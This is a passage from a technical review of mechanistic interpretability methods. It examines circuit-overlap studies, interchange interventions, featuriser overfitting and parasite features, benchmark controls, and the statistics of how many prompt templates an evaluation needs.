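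Wu and colleagues also checked whether sparse training, which leaves a model with few non-zero weights, makes different templates share a circuit. They used small models trained on code. One task was to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, and the other was to predict what follows "else" or "elif". As the number of non-zero weights fell from 14.8 million to 0.9 million, the overlap between circuits for different templates rose from 0.31 to 0.34 on the first task and from 0.36 to 0.45 on the second.

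Overlap between the two tasks also rose, so the sparser models may have been using the same parts for more purposes. Two ordinary dense models had overlaps of 0.37 and 0.38 on the first task and 0.39 and 0.42 on the second, so there is little sign that sparsity solves the problem.

### The same task with rarer words

Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* that circuits that look different can be equivalent. They kept the task and the prompt layout fixed and varied only how common the words were in the training data. Each prompt consists of five unrelated words, a target word, ten more unrelated words, and the first five again. The model should then copy the target.

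Four conditions each used words from a different frequency band, all in lower case and matched for length. A fifth used words from all four bands in proportion to their frequency. Makou and colleagues found three circuits per condition in each of five Pythia models, from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, for a total of 75. They generated new prompts for each circuit. Their search method, ACDC, removes a connection if replacing its value with one from a corrupted prompt changes the output by less than a set threshold.

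| Model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Accuracy, own band | Accuracy, other bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| 160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| 410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| 1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| 1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 0.88 | 0.86 |

Changing the band reliably lowers the overlap, but only by 0.013 to 0.032. Most of the difference between circuits exists even when the band stays the same. In the 1.4B model, only 21 to 27 percent of connections appear in all three circuits from one band. Yet when a circuit runs on the test prompts of another draw from its band, it averages 99 to 102 percent of its accuracy on its own test prompts, depending on the model. This is the strongest evidence that the method picks among circuits that work equally well.

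An overlap of 0.37 is hard to interpret without such a baseline. Wu and colleagues found this overlap between different templates in one of the dense code models, and Makou and colleagues found a similar overlap between repeated searches on one band in Pythia-1.4B. The two studies use different methods and circuit sizes, so the figures are not directly comparable, but neither is enough by itself to show that two circuits are different mechanisms.

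The bands also share a core of connections found in at least three of the five conditions. The connections found in all five keep 71 percent of the full circuit's accuracy in the smallest model but only 14 percent in the largest. Adding those found in three or four closes at least 99 percent of the remaining gap in every model above 70M parameters. This core could still combine parts of two mechanisms, as the circuits that Rai and colleagues found on mixed datasets did, so the result needs support from the other tests.

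Makou and colleagues also report that connections specific to one band help the other bands almost as much. In the 1.4B model, adding them to the strict core raised accuracy by 0.76 on their own band and by 0.73 on the others. But in every model, the increase on the circuit's own band equals the accuracy gap between the core and the full circuit, so the added connections were probably all of the circuit's connections outside the core, including those shared by several bands. If so, this test mostly repeats the transfer result in the table above.

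When circuits transfer well in only one direction between frequency bands, the cause may be the number of connections that survived the threshold rather than a real difference between the bands. In the 1.4B model, circuits from the two lower bands score 92 percent on words from the two higher bands, but circuits from the higher bands score 72 percent on words from the lower bands. Makou and colleagues attribute this to size, because the low-frequency circuits keep more connections (3.2 percent, against 2.5 percent for the most frequent words). On a second task, subject–verb agreement, the low-frequency circuits were not consistently larger, and four of the five models transferred better in the opposite direction.

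### Swapping internal states, and a difference planted on purpose

A circuit can work on both bands even if the model normally uses different routes for them. Makou and colleagues therefore also ran interchange interventions that do not depend on the circuits. They replaced the residual stream at the last token of one prompt with that of another and checked whether the model then gave the other prompt's target. At the best layer, this succeeded at least 94 percent of the time for every pair of bands in the four larger models. Success rates for swaps between bands and swaps within a band differed by at most 0.4 points.

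The weakness of this test is that its best results come from late layers. In three of the five models, the best layer appears to be the last, where swapping the whole vector has to work. In the 1B and 1.4B models, the best layer is somewhat earlier, but still late enough that the model may already have found the target. The swaps therefore show that the bands represent the answer in a compatible form, but they are little evidence of how the model computed it.

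A negative result also needs a positive control, to show that the tests can detect a real difference. Makou and colleagues trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. The first token of the prompt indicates which rule applies. Under one rule, the model must find an earlier occurrence of the query word and copy the word after it. Under the other, it must ignore the rest of the prompt and answer from a table it memorised in training.

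Seven of the models learned both rules. In six of them, disabling the attention heads in the upper three of the four layers disrupted copying but not the memorised answers, while disabling the MLP blocks in those layers had the opposite effect. This showed, before any search for circuits, that the two rules used different parts of the model. The full procedure then gave these averages over the six models.

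| Comparison | Edge overlap | Accuracy after transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Two circuits for the same rule | 0.79 | nearly 1.00 |
| Circuits for different rules | 0.21 | 0.58 |

Circuits of these sizes would have an overlap of 0.14 by chance. Each answer is compared only with the one that the other rule would give, so 0.58 is not far above guessing. The procedure can clearly detect a large difference, but it is less clear that it could detect a subtle one, such as two attention routes in a pretrained model that share most of their heads.

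The main limit on what Makou and colleagues can show about templates is that they varied individual words in their prompts but not the phrasing. The closest they came to testing a new template was removing the ten unrelated words between the target and the repeated words in Pythia-160M. On these shorter prompts, the circuit found on the usual prompts scored 89 percent, higher than the 83 percent scored by the circuit found on the shorter prompts themselves. On the usual prompts, the circuit from the shorter prompts scored 80 percent, compared with 92 percent for the usual circuit.

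Both studies examined subject–verb agreement in Pythia-160M. Makou and colleagues varied noun frequency and found a circuit overlap of 0.69 between frequency bands and 0.71 within them. When Wu and colleagues varied the template, the circuits separated visibly. The methods differ, but sentence structure probably affects the circuit more than word frequency does. A finding that word frequency makes no functional difference therefore may not apply to templates.

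### Keeping single connections or whole components

Whether transfer succeeds also depends on which connections the researcher leaves intact. In an edge-level test, only the connections in the circuit carry values from the base input. In a source-level test, any component with at least one outgoing connection in the circuit keeps all its outgoing connections. If a head feeds 200 later components and the circuit includes three of those connections, the source-level test keeps all 200.

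Makou and colleagues compared the edge-level and source-level tests on the strict core, the connections found in all five conditions. In Pythia-1.4B, the core's accuracy was 0.12 at the edge level and about 0.97 at the source level, a difference of 85 points. In the 70M model, the difference was 22 points. These figures apply only to the core. Full circuits have less room to improve because most already score about 0.9 at the edge level.

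A source-level test, which evaluates whole components, can therefore make a circuit appear to transfer even when the circuit's connections are not enough to reproduce the behaviour. Makou and colleagues say that most circuit studies use this kind of test. Whether a study compares components or connections also affects whether two circuits count as the same. Nainani and colleagues found the same 26 heads on every variant of the Mary and John task, but the new variants needed extra connections.

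### Tests that separate the two explanations

None of these studies has run all the tests on a change of template. The two explanations predict different results for three of the tests.

| Test | One mechanism, equivalent circuits | Different mechanisms |
|---|---|---|
| Find several circuits for each template | Overlap within a template is often about as low as between templates | Overlap within a template is much higher |
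| Run each template's circuit on the other template | Both circuits work | Each circuit fails on the other template |
| Swap internal states between templates | Swaps work as often as within a template | Swaps work less often |

Repeating the extraction gives a baseline for overlap. Each search should use new prompts from the same template and produce a circuit of the same size. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if its mean overlap is above 0.8 across at least 100 resampled datasets. None of the resampled circuits in the table above meets that threshold. Repetition can be slow. The 75 copying circuits took about 736 GPU hours, or about ten hours each, though gradient methods are much faster. Even high overlap within a template isn't decisive, because a method can make the same arbitrary choice every time.

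Cross-template transfer addresses that problem if the test is at the edge level, runs in both directions and compares circuits of equal size. The test also has to handle prompts on which the model has only a slight preference, because faithfulness is unstable there. Wu and colleagues show one prompt on which the faithfulness of a circuit with 31 connections was off by 0.27, while that of a larger circuit was off by about 80.

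They recommend adding up the effects over all prompts before dividing the circuit's total by the full model's. For example, if the full model's effect is 4 on one prompt and 0.1 on another, and the circuit's is 3.6 and 0.3, faithfulness for each prompt is 0.9 and 3, which looks like a serious failure on the second. The ratio of the totals is 3.9/4.1, or about 0.95.

A circuit can also transfer between prompts that the model handles with different mechanisms. ACDC, as Makou and colleagues used it, keeps or drops a connection at all token positions together. The model might use the same connection at different words and for different purposes in two templates, and a transferred circuit would then work on both. This matters more for templates than for word frequency, because a new template changes the positions of the words.

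Swapping internal states can expose a difference in mechanism if the swap takes place before the model computes its answer. On the Mary and John task, a researcher could take the vector at the second "John" in an active sentence and insert it at the second "John" in a passive one. If earlier layers mark the repeated name in the same way in both, the model should still answer "Mary". Swaps between two active sentences and between two passive ones serve as controls, since a swap can also fail because the vector carries information about word order. Each template needs to serve as both the source of the vector and the base that receives it, because the change of format that Muratore and Mathis tested did much more harm on one side than on the other.

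Planting a known difference between mechanisms shows whether the tests can detect one, and therefore whether a negative result is informative. The two-rule task could be used for this if the wording of the prompt determined the rule, instead of a special first token. Planting differences of several sizes would be more informative, from separate attention and MLP routes down to two routes that share all but a few heads. The smallest difference that the tests detect would then limit what a researcher can claim when two templates appear to share a mechanism.

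## How a method can overfit a benchmark

A method overfits a benchmark when its score rises but it gets no better at locating anything. Sometimes this is ordinary statistical overfitting, where a feature fits the training cities too closely or the researcher picks a setting that happened to do well on the test data. Testing on fresh data reveals both problems. In other cases, the feature works on any number of new prompts, but only because swapping it sends information along a route the model does not normally use. Fresh data cannot reveal this, so detecting it requires a different kind of check.

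### Training on the metric

MDAS minimises a loss with the same two parts as its RAVEL score, one for changing the target attribute and one for leaving the others unchanged. Training a method on what it will be scored on is fair as long as the test data are new. A spam filter, for example, is trained to classify emails correctly and then scored on how many new emails it classifies correctly. Huang and colleagues likewise test each feature on entities or templates that were missing from its training data.

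Testing on new templates guards against overfitting less well than testing on new entities. Adding the isolation term to DAS raised its Disentangle score by 3.6 points on new entities and 8.3 points on new templates. For DBM the gains were 1.5 and 4.1. So training on the whole metric helped both methods more than twice as much on new templates, where they had already seen the test entities. Some of the extra gain may come from fitting those entities, but probably not all of it, because DBM shows it too, and DBM only selects neurons, which leaves little room to memorise cities.

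Held-out data of either kind also covers only the attributes in the benchmark. For a continent feature, Iso measures the effect on the city's country, language, latitude, longitude and timezone, the same five attributes used to train MDAS. The vector for Paris presumably carries other facts too. If swapping the continent feature from Tokyo into Paris also changed the river from the Seine to the Sumida, the scores would not fall.

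A researcher could check for this by leaving one attribute out of the loss. For example, they could train MDAS to find a continent feature without penalising changes to the language, then measure how often intervening on that feature changes the language. If the language changes about as rarely as it does after training with the full loss, the feature is specific to continents. If it changes about as often as it does with plain DAS, MDAS has only learned to protect the attributes included in its loss. RAVEL's existing data would be enough for this test.

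### Choosing the best of many scores

Researchers rarely know beforehand which layer, feature size or token position will work, so they try many and report the best. If they choose the best setting and score it on the same data, the score is too high on average, because a setting is more likely to be chosen when chance errors raise its score.

Suppose a feature has a true score of 60 at each of 32 layers, and each measured score has a random error with a standard deviation of 1 point. The measured score at any one layer averages 60, but the highest of the 32 averages 62.1. If the researcher instead picks the layer on development data and scores it once on test data, the test score averages 60, because the random errors that influenced the choice do not affect the test score. The table shows the average excess over the true score for different numbers of options, assuming equally good options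 with independent errors.

| Options compared | Excess, 1-point error | Excess, 3-point error |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.2 | 3.5 |
| 32 (every layer) | 2.1 | 6.2 |
| 128 (every layer, four feature sizes) | 2.6 | 7.8 |

In practice the excess is smaller, because some layers are clearly worse than others and never get the top score. The layers are also scored on the same test pairs, so their errors tend to rise and fall together. With five layers that could plausibly score highest and a correlation of 0.5 between their errors, a 1-point error gives an excess of about 0.8 points.

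Huang and colleagues may have chosen each method's best layer using the test data, which would inflate the scores, but their paper doesn't make this clear. A bias of about one point could not explain MDAS's 11-point lead on cities, but it could easily explain DAS's 0.2-point lead on physical objects. The bias also differs between methods, because the best score is more likely to be high by chance when a method has more settings to try or noisier scores.

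Arad and colleagues report a mean over layers for MIB's feature track. This mean has no such bias because computing it involves no selection, but it includes layers where the model may not represent the variable at all.

The simplest control is to make every choice using only development data. A researcher who has already used the test data to choose a subspace can compare it with random subspaces, provided that they go through the same search. For example, a fair comparison for the best of 32 learned subspaces is the best of 32 random ones rather than the average random one.

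### Featurisers that can fit almost anything

DAS can only rotate activations, and a model may encode some concepts in ways that no rotation isolates. A more flexible featuriser could find them, but it could also do the task itself. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the featuriser is unrestricted, interchange interventions can make practically any algorithm appear to match any network that solves the task.

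The proof assumes that each input produces a distinct activation at every layer, and that each possible output has an activation that produces it. An unrestricted featuriser can then work like a lookup table, even though it must be reversible. It can identify the base and the source from their activations, and arrange the new coordinates so that each mixture of the two converts back into an activation that gives the predicted answer. Every swap then succeeds, whatever the network was computing.

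The theorem only shows that such a featuriser exists, so Sutter and colleagues also tried to train one. They used the Mary and John task and Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters. The hypothesis was that the model stores a single binary variable recording whether the giver is the first or second person named. Switching its value should then make the model give the other name.

Only the models with 160 and 410 million parameters had learned the task. A non-linear featuriser found the variable in models of every size, although less accurately in the two smallest ones after full training. It also reached 100 percent accuracy on models with random weights. The largest model began to do the task at around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer featuriser was almost perfect at every step. A linear featuriser's accuracy roughly followed the model's own and came close to perfect only at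 the end of training.

In a second experiment, where a small network seemed to store its variables depended on the type of featuriser. The network had to decide whether two comparisons gave the same result. With linear featurisers, the variables for the comparisons were much harder to find in the third layer than in the first two. With a non-linear featuriser, accuracy was nearly perfect at all three layers, and it exceeded 80 percent even in a network with random weights.

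The non-linear featuriser's near-perfect results on the Mary and John task came from test prompts with names that also appeared in training. When Sutter and colleagues used different names in the training and test prompts, it scored poorly. Held-out entities can therefore expose this kind of overfitting, while new templates filled with familiar names might not. The new names in MIB's private test set give it some protection against this problem.

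One reply to the theorem is that a featuriser has to work on new inputs, and proving that one exists for known inputs does not show that training can find one that generalises. Sutter and colleagues accept this and regard generalisation as central. Another reply is to allow only linear featurisers. They consider this reasonable if the researcher has grounds to expect a linear encoding, but it assumes part of what the experiment was meant to test. On their own task they lean towards the linear result because it followed the model's ability more closely, though they admit they cannot justify this formally. The linear featuriser also sometimes scored above the model's own accuracy.

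The theorem casts some doubt on the non-linear entries in the 2025 competition, where Hirlimann and colleagues raised the best-layer score for country on Llama from 64 to 79. But unlimited flexibility probably does not explain the gain. The added network operates only during training, and the simpler version without it did no better than DAS on the carried 1, where a featuriser that could fit anything should have beaten DAS.

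Repeating the training on a copy of Llama with random weights would be a more direct check. If the score for country were still near 79, the trained model's score would not be evidence that it represents countries.

### Swaps that use a pathway the model does not

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov, Lange, Geiger and Nanda, 2023) describes how linear featurisers can also go wrong. Suppose one direction in the activations differs between base and source, but no later part of the model uses it. A second direction would change the output, but it is dormant, meaning that it has the same value on all ordinary inputs. Patching a feature that lies between the two directions turns a difference in the first into a change in the second.

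A model with three neurons can show this. For an input x, the first and third neurons hold x, and the second always holds 0. The output is twice the second neuron plus the third, so it normally equals x, and only the third neuron contributes to it. The base input is x = 1, the source input is x = 5, and the proposed feature is the sum of the first two neurons.

The base activations are (1, 0, 1). The swap sets the sum to the source's value of 5 and keeps the difference between the two neurons at 1. The new activations are (3, 2, 1) and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The swap succeeds perfectly even though the feature leaves out the only neuron that the network uses.

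Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion, and argue that such a feature is unfaithful because it depends on a direction that doesn't affect the rest of the model. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues (2024) replied that a genuine feature may also lie partly along such a direction. For instance, a layer might write a concept equally to two neurons while later layers read only one. The sum of the two neurons is then a sensible feature, even though later layers don't read half of it.

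The two cases give different results when the researcher swaps only the part that later layers read. With two equal neurons, that part carries the concept and the swap still works. In the three-neuron network, that part is the second neuron, which is 0 in both runs, so the swap does nothing. This test is harder to interpret in a large model, where a genuine feature may need the part that later layers don't read to separate it from other concepts.

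*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a broader version of the problem, in which neither direction has to be dormant or unread. It begins with a deliberately absurd claim, that the gender of a sentence's subject decides whether the verb is singular or plural. Suppose a language model has an extra neuron with no outgoing connections, whose value is −1 for a man and +1 for a woman. Another direction controls the verb. Its value is −1 for a singular subject, and any value above 0 produces "are".

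For "The man next to the counter", the gender and verb values are (−1, −1). A researcher swaps in a feature from "The woman next to the counter", which has values (+1, −1). If the feature lies halfway between the two directions, the swap adds half of the gender difference to each value and gives (0, 0), which leaves the verb on the boundary. A rotation can add at most half of the gender difference to the verb's value, but a general linear featuriser could add twice the difference, raising that value from −1 to 3. The model would then output "are", as the absurd claim predicts.

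This is also possible in real models. *Parasite Features* applied a rotation followed by a general linear map on only two coordinates in Pythia-1B. The resulting feature made the subject's gender control the verb on held-out test prompts, with a much stronger effect than a rotation alone.

This matters because a spurious result doesn't always look absurd. The same slightly more flexible featuriser also found a plausible variable from MIB, the carried 1 in addition, which DAS has trouble finding in Llama-3.1 8B. Sutter and colleagues think the feature it found is spurious too, for three reasons.

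They first removed the two-dimensional subspace at layer 20. Llama's accuracy on addition fell from 99.1 to 98.8 percent, compared with an average of 99.1 percent after removing random subspaces of the same size. About 45 percent of all pairs of final digits produce a carry, so a model that had lost track of the carry should make far more mistakes. (A model can sometimes compensate for a missing part, so the small loss is strong evidence but not proof.)

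They also moved the activation to points all over the two-dimensional space and recorded the answers. Prompts with and without a carry differed along one direction, but moving the activation along the perpendicular direction raised or lowered the answer by 10. For a real feature, the grammatical number of a subject, each prompt's activation already lay in the region that produces that prompt's verb form.

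Finally, they trained featurisers that used the same difference between prompts to shift the answer by amounts other than 10. A carry always adds 10, so the featurisers must have created the link between that difference and the other shifts. Llama may still have a carry feature, possibly represented non-linearly.

Held-out prompts do not expose these features, because both directions are real and play the same roles on new inputs. It is unclear how far the problem extends to RAVEL. The published cases involve variables with two values, whereas a false country feature would have to connect many countries to the right outputs. But the features that DAS learns on RAVEL often have 512 or 2,048 dimensions, which leaves more room for such connections than a single direction does. Sutter and colleagues prove that rotations can also produce parasite features, though under stricter conditions.

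### One task, used again and again

A field can overfit a benchmark even if every paper keeps its test data separate. The Mary and John task, which Méloux and colleagues list among three standard interpretability tasks, is the obvious candidate. Researchers designing a new method usually know how earlier ones did on this task, and they are likely to drop ideas that fail on it. This selects methods by their results on the task, much as a researcher might select the best layer. Using new names in the test set does not correct for this, because it tests whether a circuit works for other names, not whether the method works on other kinds of sentence.

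The competition results are consistent with a preference for easy tasks. All five circuit entries in the results table have CMD scores for this task on GPT-2 and Qwen, but none has a score for the harder ARC questions. On GPT-2, the older gradient methods already score almost perfectly on this task, leaving almost no room for improvement, while the harder ARC questions leave much more. Arad and colleagues point out that the missing scores may instead be due to limited computing resources.

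A team can similarly overfit a private test set through repeated submissions. It never sees the questions, but it can use each score to decide whether to keep its latest change. MIB's leaderboard remains open, and its private set has 1,000 examples for the Mary and John task but only 50 for the colour questions.

Suppose a team submits 20 versions of a method, all with a true accuracy of 90 percent and with independent errors. The best of the 20 scores averages 97 percent on a benchmark of 50 examples and just under 92 percent on one of 1,000. Real versions of one method make many of the same mistakes, which reduces this inflation, but a lead of a few points on 50 examples could still be luck. Organisers can measure the inflation by collecting new private examples and scoring the old entries on them without changes. To find out whether a method works on only one task, they need to test it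 on a new task chosen after the method is final.

### What each control detects

| Control | Detects | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Control task | Memorised entities; featurisers that create a connection themselves | Methods tuned to one task |
| Network with random weights | Featurisers that do the task themselves | Features that exploit a trained model's real directions |
| Random circuit or subspace | Scores that any choice of parts would get; lucky choices, if it goes through the same search | Flexible featurisers, unused pathways, overused tasks |
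| Planted circuit | Methods that reproduce the output with the wrong parts | Failures that occur only in ordinary models |
| Private test set | Choices made on public test data; memorised entities, if its entities are new | Unused pathways, unlisted attributes, repeated submission |

Hewitt and Liang introduced control tasks for probes in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). They gave each word a random label and trained a probe to predict it. Because the labels are random, the probe can succeed only by memorising them. Subtracting its accuracy on the random task from its accuracy on the real task shows how much it does beyond memorising. On RAVEL, this control is informative only when the test cities also appear in training, because no method can predict a random label for a new city.

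For interventions, the control can test for a connection that the model should not have, such as gender changing a verb's number. *CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024) had already adapted control tasks to interventions. If a method scores 85 on the real claim and 80 on a nonsensical one, the 85 is weak evidence for the real claim, though the claim may still be true. Pythia-1B represents both gender and grammatical number, yet an intervention still succeeded on the nonsensical link between them.

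Running a method on a network with random weights tests the whole procedure at once. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) is named after a brain-scanning study in which a standard analysis seemed to find meaningful activity in a dead fish. Finding a giver variable in an untrained Pythia model would be the same kind of error. But passing this control doesn't rule out overfitting on a trained model. Linear featurisers scored far below perfect on untrained models, probably because those models have no useful direction for steering the output. Training creates such directions, which makes a parasite feature possible.

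Random circuits are the weakest of these controls. They show what score a circuit gets from its size alone, but any method that fits the test at all will beat them, whether or not it has overfitted.

Planted circuits are a much more demanding test because the correct circuit is known. *InterpBench* (2024) provides small transformers trained to implement a specified circuit, and the training also discourages other components from affecting the output. MIB includes a test against a known circuit, where a method gets no credit for reproducing the output with the wrong connections. None of the five competition entries has a score on that test, so there is no evidence from known circuits on whether their gains came from finding better circuits.

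A researcher could plant the inert gender neuron from *Parasite Features* in an ordinary model and check whether a method's feature relies on it. This would catch a method that exploits information the model does not use, although one artificial neuron may be an easier case than unused directions that arose in training.

Private test sets prevent a team from choosing its settings on the final examples, at least until it has submitted many times. Whether they detect other overfitting depends on whether they contain new names or only new templates. Parasite features would probably pass either kind of test, so a high private score still needs a control task or an ablation to support it.

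## How many templates a conclusion needs, and of what kinds

RAVEL's Context test for cities has about 33,000 pairs of prompts, but the version for Llama2-7B has only 90 city templates for six attributes. If the templates are divided evenly, each attribute has about 15, and a quarter of those are in the test set. A claim that a continent feature works in new wordings is therefore based on about four new wordings, each filled in with hundreds of cities.

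Adding cities doesn't help much. If one of the four wordings happens to suit a method, testing another thousand cities will make the score for that wording more precise, but will give no information about untested wordings.

### The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy

Psychologists have faced this problem too. Suppose an experimenter shows 20 nouns and 20 verbs to 100 people, who respond faster to the nouns. The standard analysis at the time treated the people as a random sample but the words as fixed. A significant result then meant that new people would probably also respond faster to those 20 nouns than to those 20 verbs. It was weak evidence about nouns in general, because the experimenter might have picked easy ones. In 1973 the psychologist Herbert Clark called this mistake the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy.

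Clark's remedy combined two statistics. F₁ compares the effect with how much it varies between people, and F₂ compares it with how much it varies between words.

min F′ = F₁F₂ / (F₁ + F₂)

If F₁ is 20 and F₂ is 5, min F′ is 4. It is always lower than both F₁ and F₂, so an effect has to be consistent across both people and words to be significant. The *Journal of Memory and Language* once expected authors to report it.

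Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, used simulations to measure how often such tests find an effect that isn't there. In extreme cases, F₁ or F₂ alone gave false positives at least ten times as often as intended, which is at least half the time with the usual target of 5 percent. The combined test, by contrast, is very conservative when the words differ little from one another.

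*Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* finds the same mistake in brain imaging. It argues that most researchers would distrust a comparison of five very different people with five others, yet many routinely choose their stimuli that way. The usual analysis inflates effects by an amount that depends predictably on the number of stimuli, so using more stimuli reduces the inflation.

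Yarkoni's *The generalizability crisis* extends the argument to tasks and research sites. Psychologists want their findings to hold across these too, but they rarely include them as sources of random variation, so their claims are much broader than what their statistics measure. The claim "The model stores continents in this subspace" is too broad in the same way if the evidence is a mean over four wordings. A researcher can treat those wordings as fixed if they claim only that the feature works in those four, but few readers care about four particular wordings.

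### The error in an average score

Suppose a researcher tests a feature on every combination of T templates and E entities. Some templates are easier than others, some entities are easier than others, and some combinations go better or worse than both would suggest. If these effects are independent and the templates and entities are random samples, the variance of the mean score is

Var = s_T²/T + s_E²/E + s_TE²/(TE)

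Here s_T is the standard deviation between templates, s_E is that between entities, and s_TE covers everything else. The square root of the variance is the standard error, roughly how far the measured mean typically lies from the mean over all templates and entities of the same kind. Only the first term contains s_T, and adding entities does not change that term.

To use the formula on RAVEL's cities, we have to assume some values. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, the mean is 0.5 and s_T is 0.10, so about two thirds of templates have true scores between 0.4 and 0.6. With four templates, the standard error from the templates alone is then 0.10/√4 = 0.05.

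A researcher who ignored the templates would get a very different answer. The 33,000 pairs come to 5,500 per attribute, and if each pair were an independent yes-or-no result, the standard error would be √(0.25/5,500), or about 0.007.

Even 5,500 overstates the number of pairs behind each score, because it counts the pairs for both Cause and Iso. Huang and colleagues' Context Cause scores for language, longitude and timezone are all multiples of 0.5%, which suggests about 200 pairs for each. That would raise the error from the pairs to about 0.035, before accounting for the choice of templates.

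The next table also assumes s_E = 0.20. A yes-or-no result with a mean of 0.5 has a total variance of 0.25, which leaves 0.20 for s_TE².

| Templates | Cities | Prompts | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 800 | 3,200 | 0.051 |
| 4 | 8,000 | 32,000 | 0.050 |
| 8 | 800 | 6,400 | 0.036 |
| 40 | 80 | 3,200 | 0.029 |

Using ten times as many cities barely changes the error, but using the same number of prompts (3,200) to cover 40 templates and 80 cities cuts it by nearly half.

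Very few templates also give a poor estimate of s_T, so the interval around the mean has to be wider. With four templates, a 95 percent interval extends 3.18 standard errors each way instead of the usual 1.96, which here makes it ±0.16. RAVEL's occupations have about two test templates per attribute. With two, the multiplier is 12.7 and the interval is ±0.90, on a scale from 0 to 1. Estimating one method's mean to within 0.05 would take about 18 templates.

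### Is a spread of 0.10 realistic?

Huang and colleagues publish no scores for single templates, so their tables don't give s_T. DBM's Cause scores on the Entity and Context splits allow a rough check. The Entity test uses all the templates for an attribute, and the Context test uses a quarter of them. DBM only selects neurons and has little capacity to memorise cities, so its scores on the two splits should be similar unless the choice of templates matters.

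| Attribute | Entity test | Context test | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continent | 70.0 | 58.6 | −11.4 |
| Country | 70.6 | 66.0 | −4.6 |
| Language | 54.3 | 36.0 | −18.3 |
| Latitude | 59.8 | 61.4 | +1.6 |
| Longitude | 57.0 | 69.0 | +12.0 |
| Timezone | 54.0 | 53.5 | −0.5 |

The root-mean-square change is about 10 points. The limited number of test pairs would account for about 4 points, and a template spread of 0.10 for another 4. Independent errors add as squares, so together these give only about 6 points, and the true template spread may well be higher than 0.10. However, Huang and colleagues trained a separate mask for each split, possibly of a different size, which could explain part of the change.

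The figure for circuits is much smaller. When Méloux and colleagues searched for circuits on paraphrased prompts, the circuits disagreed with the full model on an average of 15.0 percent of inputs, with a standard deviation of about 2 points (13.4 percent of the mean). But each circuit came from a whole dataset, and averaging over a dataset hides much of the difference between its wordings.

The spread also depends on what changes between templates. In tests by Rai and colleagues, rephrasing an addition question changed the circuits' faithfulness by at most about 0.03. In Muratore and Mathis's experiments, giving the base prompt digit labels made about half the swaps fail. No single value of s_T can cover both kinds of change, so a researcher has to measure it on the kinds of template the claim covers. A pilot with a dozen templates would estimate s_T to within about 20 percent, if the scores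 are roughly normally distributed.

### Comparing two methods

Comparing two methods usually takes fewer templates than scoring either one accurately, because a template that is difficult for one method tends to be difficult for the other. In an invented example, method A scores 0.70, 0.55, 0.80 and 0.45 on four templates, and method B scores 0.66, 0.53, 0.77 and 0.40. The scores vary widely across templates, but A leads by 0.04, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.05. The mean lead of 0.035 has a standard error of 0.11 if we treat the two sets of scores as unrelated, but only 0.006 if we calculate it from the four differences.

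Let δ be the smallest lead worth detecting and s_d the standard deviation of the differences between templates. For an 80 percent chance of detecting a lead of δ with a two-sided test at the 5 percent level, the number of templates is roughly

T = (1.96 + 0.84)² × s_d² / δ²

For a lead of 0.03 and an assumed s_d of 0.05, this gives 7.85 × 2.78, or about 22.

| Lead to detect | Templates if s_d = 0.05 | Templates if s_d = 0.10 |
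|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 8 | 32 |
| 0.03 | 22 | 88 |
| 0.02 | 50 | 197 |

Each figure should be about two templates higher, because s_d is itself an estimate. The calculation assumes that every template has enough pairs to give a fairly precise score. If a template has too few, the sampling error in its score becomes part of s_d.

With four templates, a benchmark can reliably detect only leads of about 0.1 or more. If the differences between templates were this small, four would be enough to establish MDAS's 39-point lead over PCA in the Context Disentangle score for a city's continent, but not most of the leads between methods ranked next to each other.

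Ignoring the templates can also make one method look better when the two are equally good. Suppose two methods perform equally well over all templates, s_d is 0.05, and a researcher compares them on four templates with 5,500 pairs for each method. Treating all the pairs as independent gives a standard error of 0.0095 for the lead, but the real one is about 0.027. The researcher would declare one method significantly better nearly half the time, close to the tenfold inflation in false positives that Forster and Dickinson found in their extreme cases.

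### What multi-prompt evaluation suggests

*Flaw or Artifact?* (2025), which compares whole language models rather than localisation methods, uses 12 prompt templates for each benchmark because of limited computing power. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, results from these templates closely match those from more than 100 prompts, both in how consistently the prompts rank the models and in how much scores vary.

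This is encouraging for anyone who can run only a dozen prompts, but 12 isn't a general rule. A dozen can be enough to measure the spread and still leave a sizeable error in the mean (0.03 if the spread is 0.10). The number needed for a stable ranking also depends on how much the methods' scores differ, and localisation methods are often only a point or two apart.

Choosing one good template instead of sampling many does not seem to work either. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) trained models on different numbers of templates per dataset, from one up to an average of 6.3. Performance kept rising as templates were added, but by less each time. The paper also compared ways of choosing a single template, and the best template for one model was usually not the best for another. The best template was the same across models for about 30 percent of datasets, and the worst was the same for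 about 43 percent. With six templates, two models would match by chance about 17 percent of the time, so the choice carries over slightly, but not enough to rely on. Of the ways of choosing a single template, random selection gave the most stable results.

These experiments are about training models to do tasks, so they don't show how many templates a localisation method needs in training. But they are a reason not to design a benchmark around the wordings that worked best on one model. RAVEL's filter does something similar by keeping the templates that Llama2-7B handles best, so an interval calculated from those templates doesn't cover the harder wordings it removes.

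### What can vary in a template

Templates can differ in the words before the entity, the words after it, its position, syntax, format, the number of worked examples, subject matter and language. A benchmark may vary some of these widely and others hardly at all.

Words before the entity can change its vector, but words after it can change only how the model uses that vector. A benchmark can test both by varying the position of the question. The question comes after the city in "{E} is in the country of" and before it in "The country that contains {E} is", so the model might represent the city differently in the second template.

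A change of syntax can turn "People in {E} speak" into "The language that people speak in {E} is". For circuits, the equivalent is switching from active to passive sentences, which changes the order in which the giver and the receiver appear. Switching from plain text to JSON changes the punctuation and the tokens next to the entity, and may also affect which part of its training data the model draws on.

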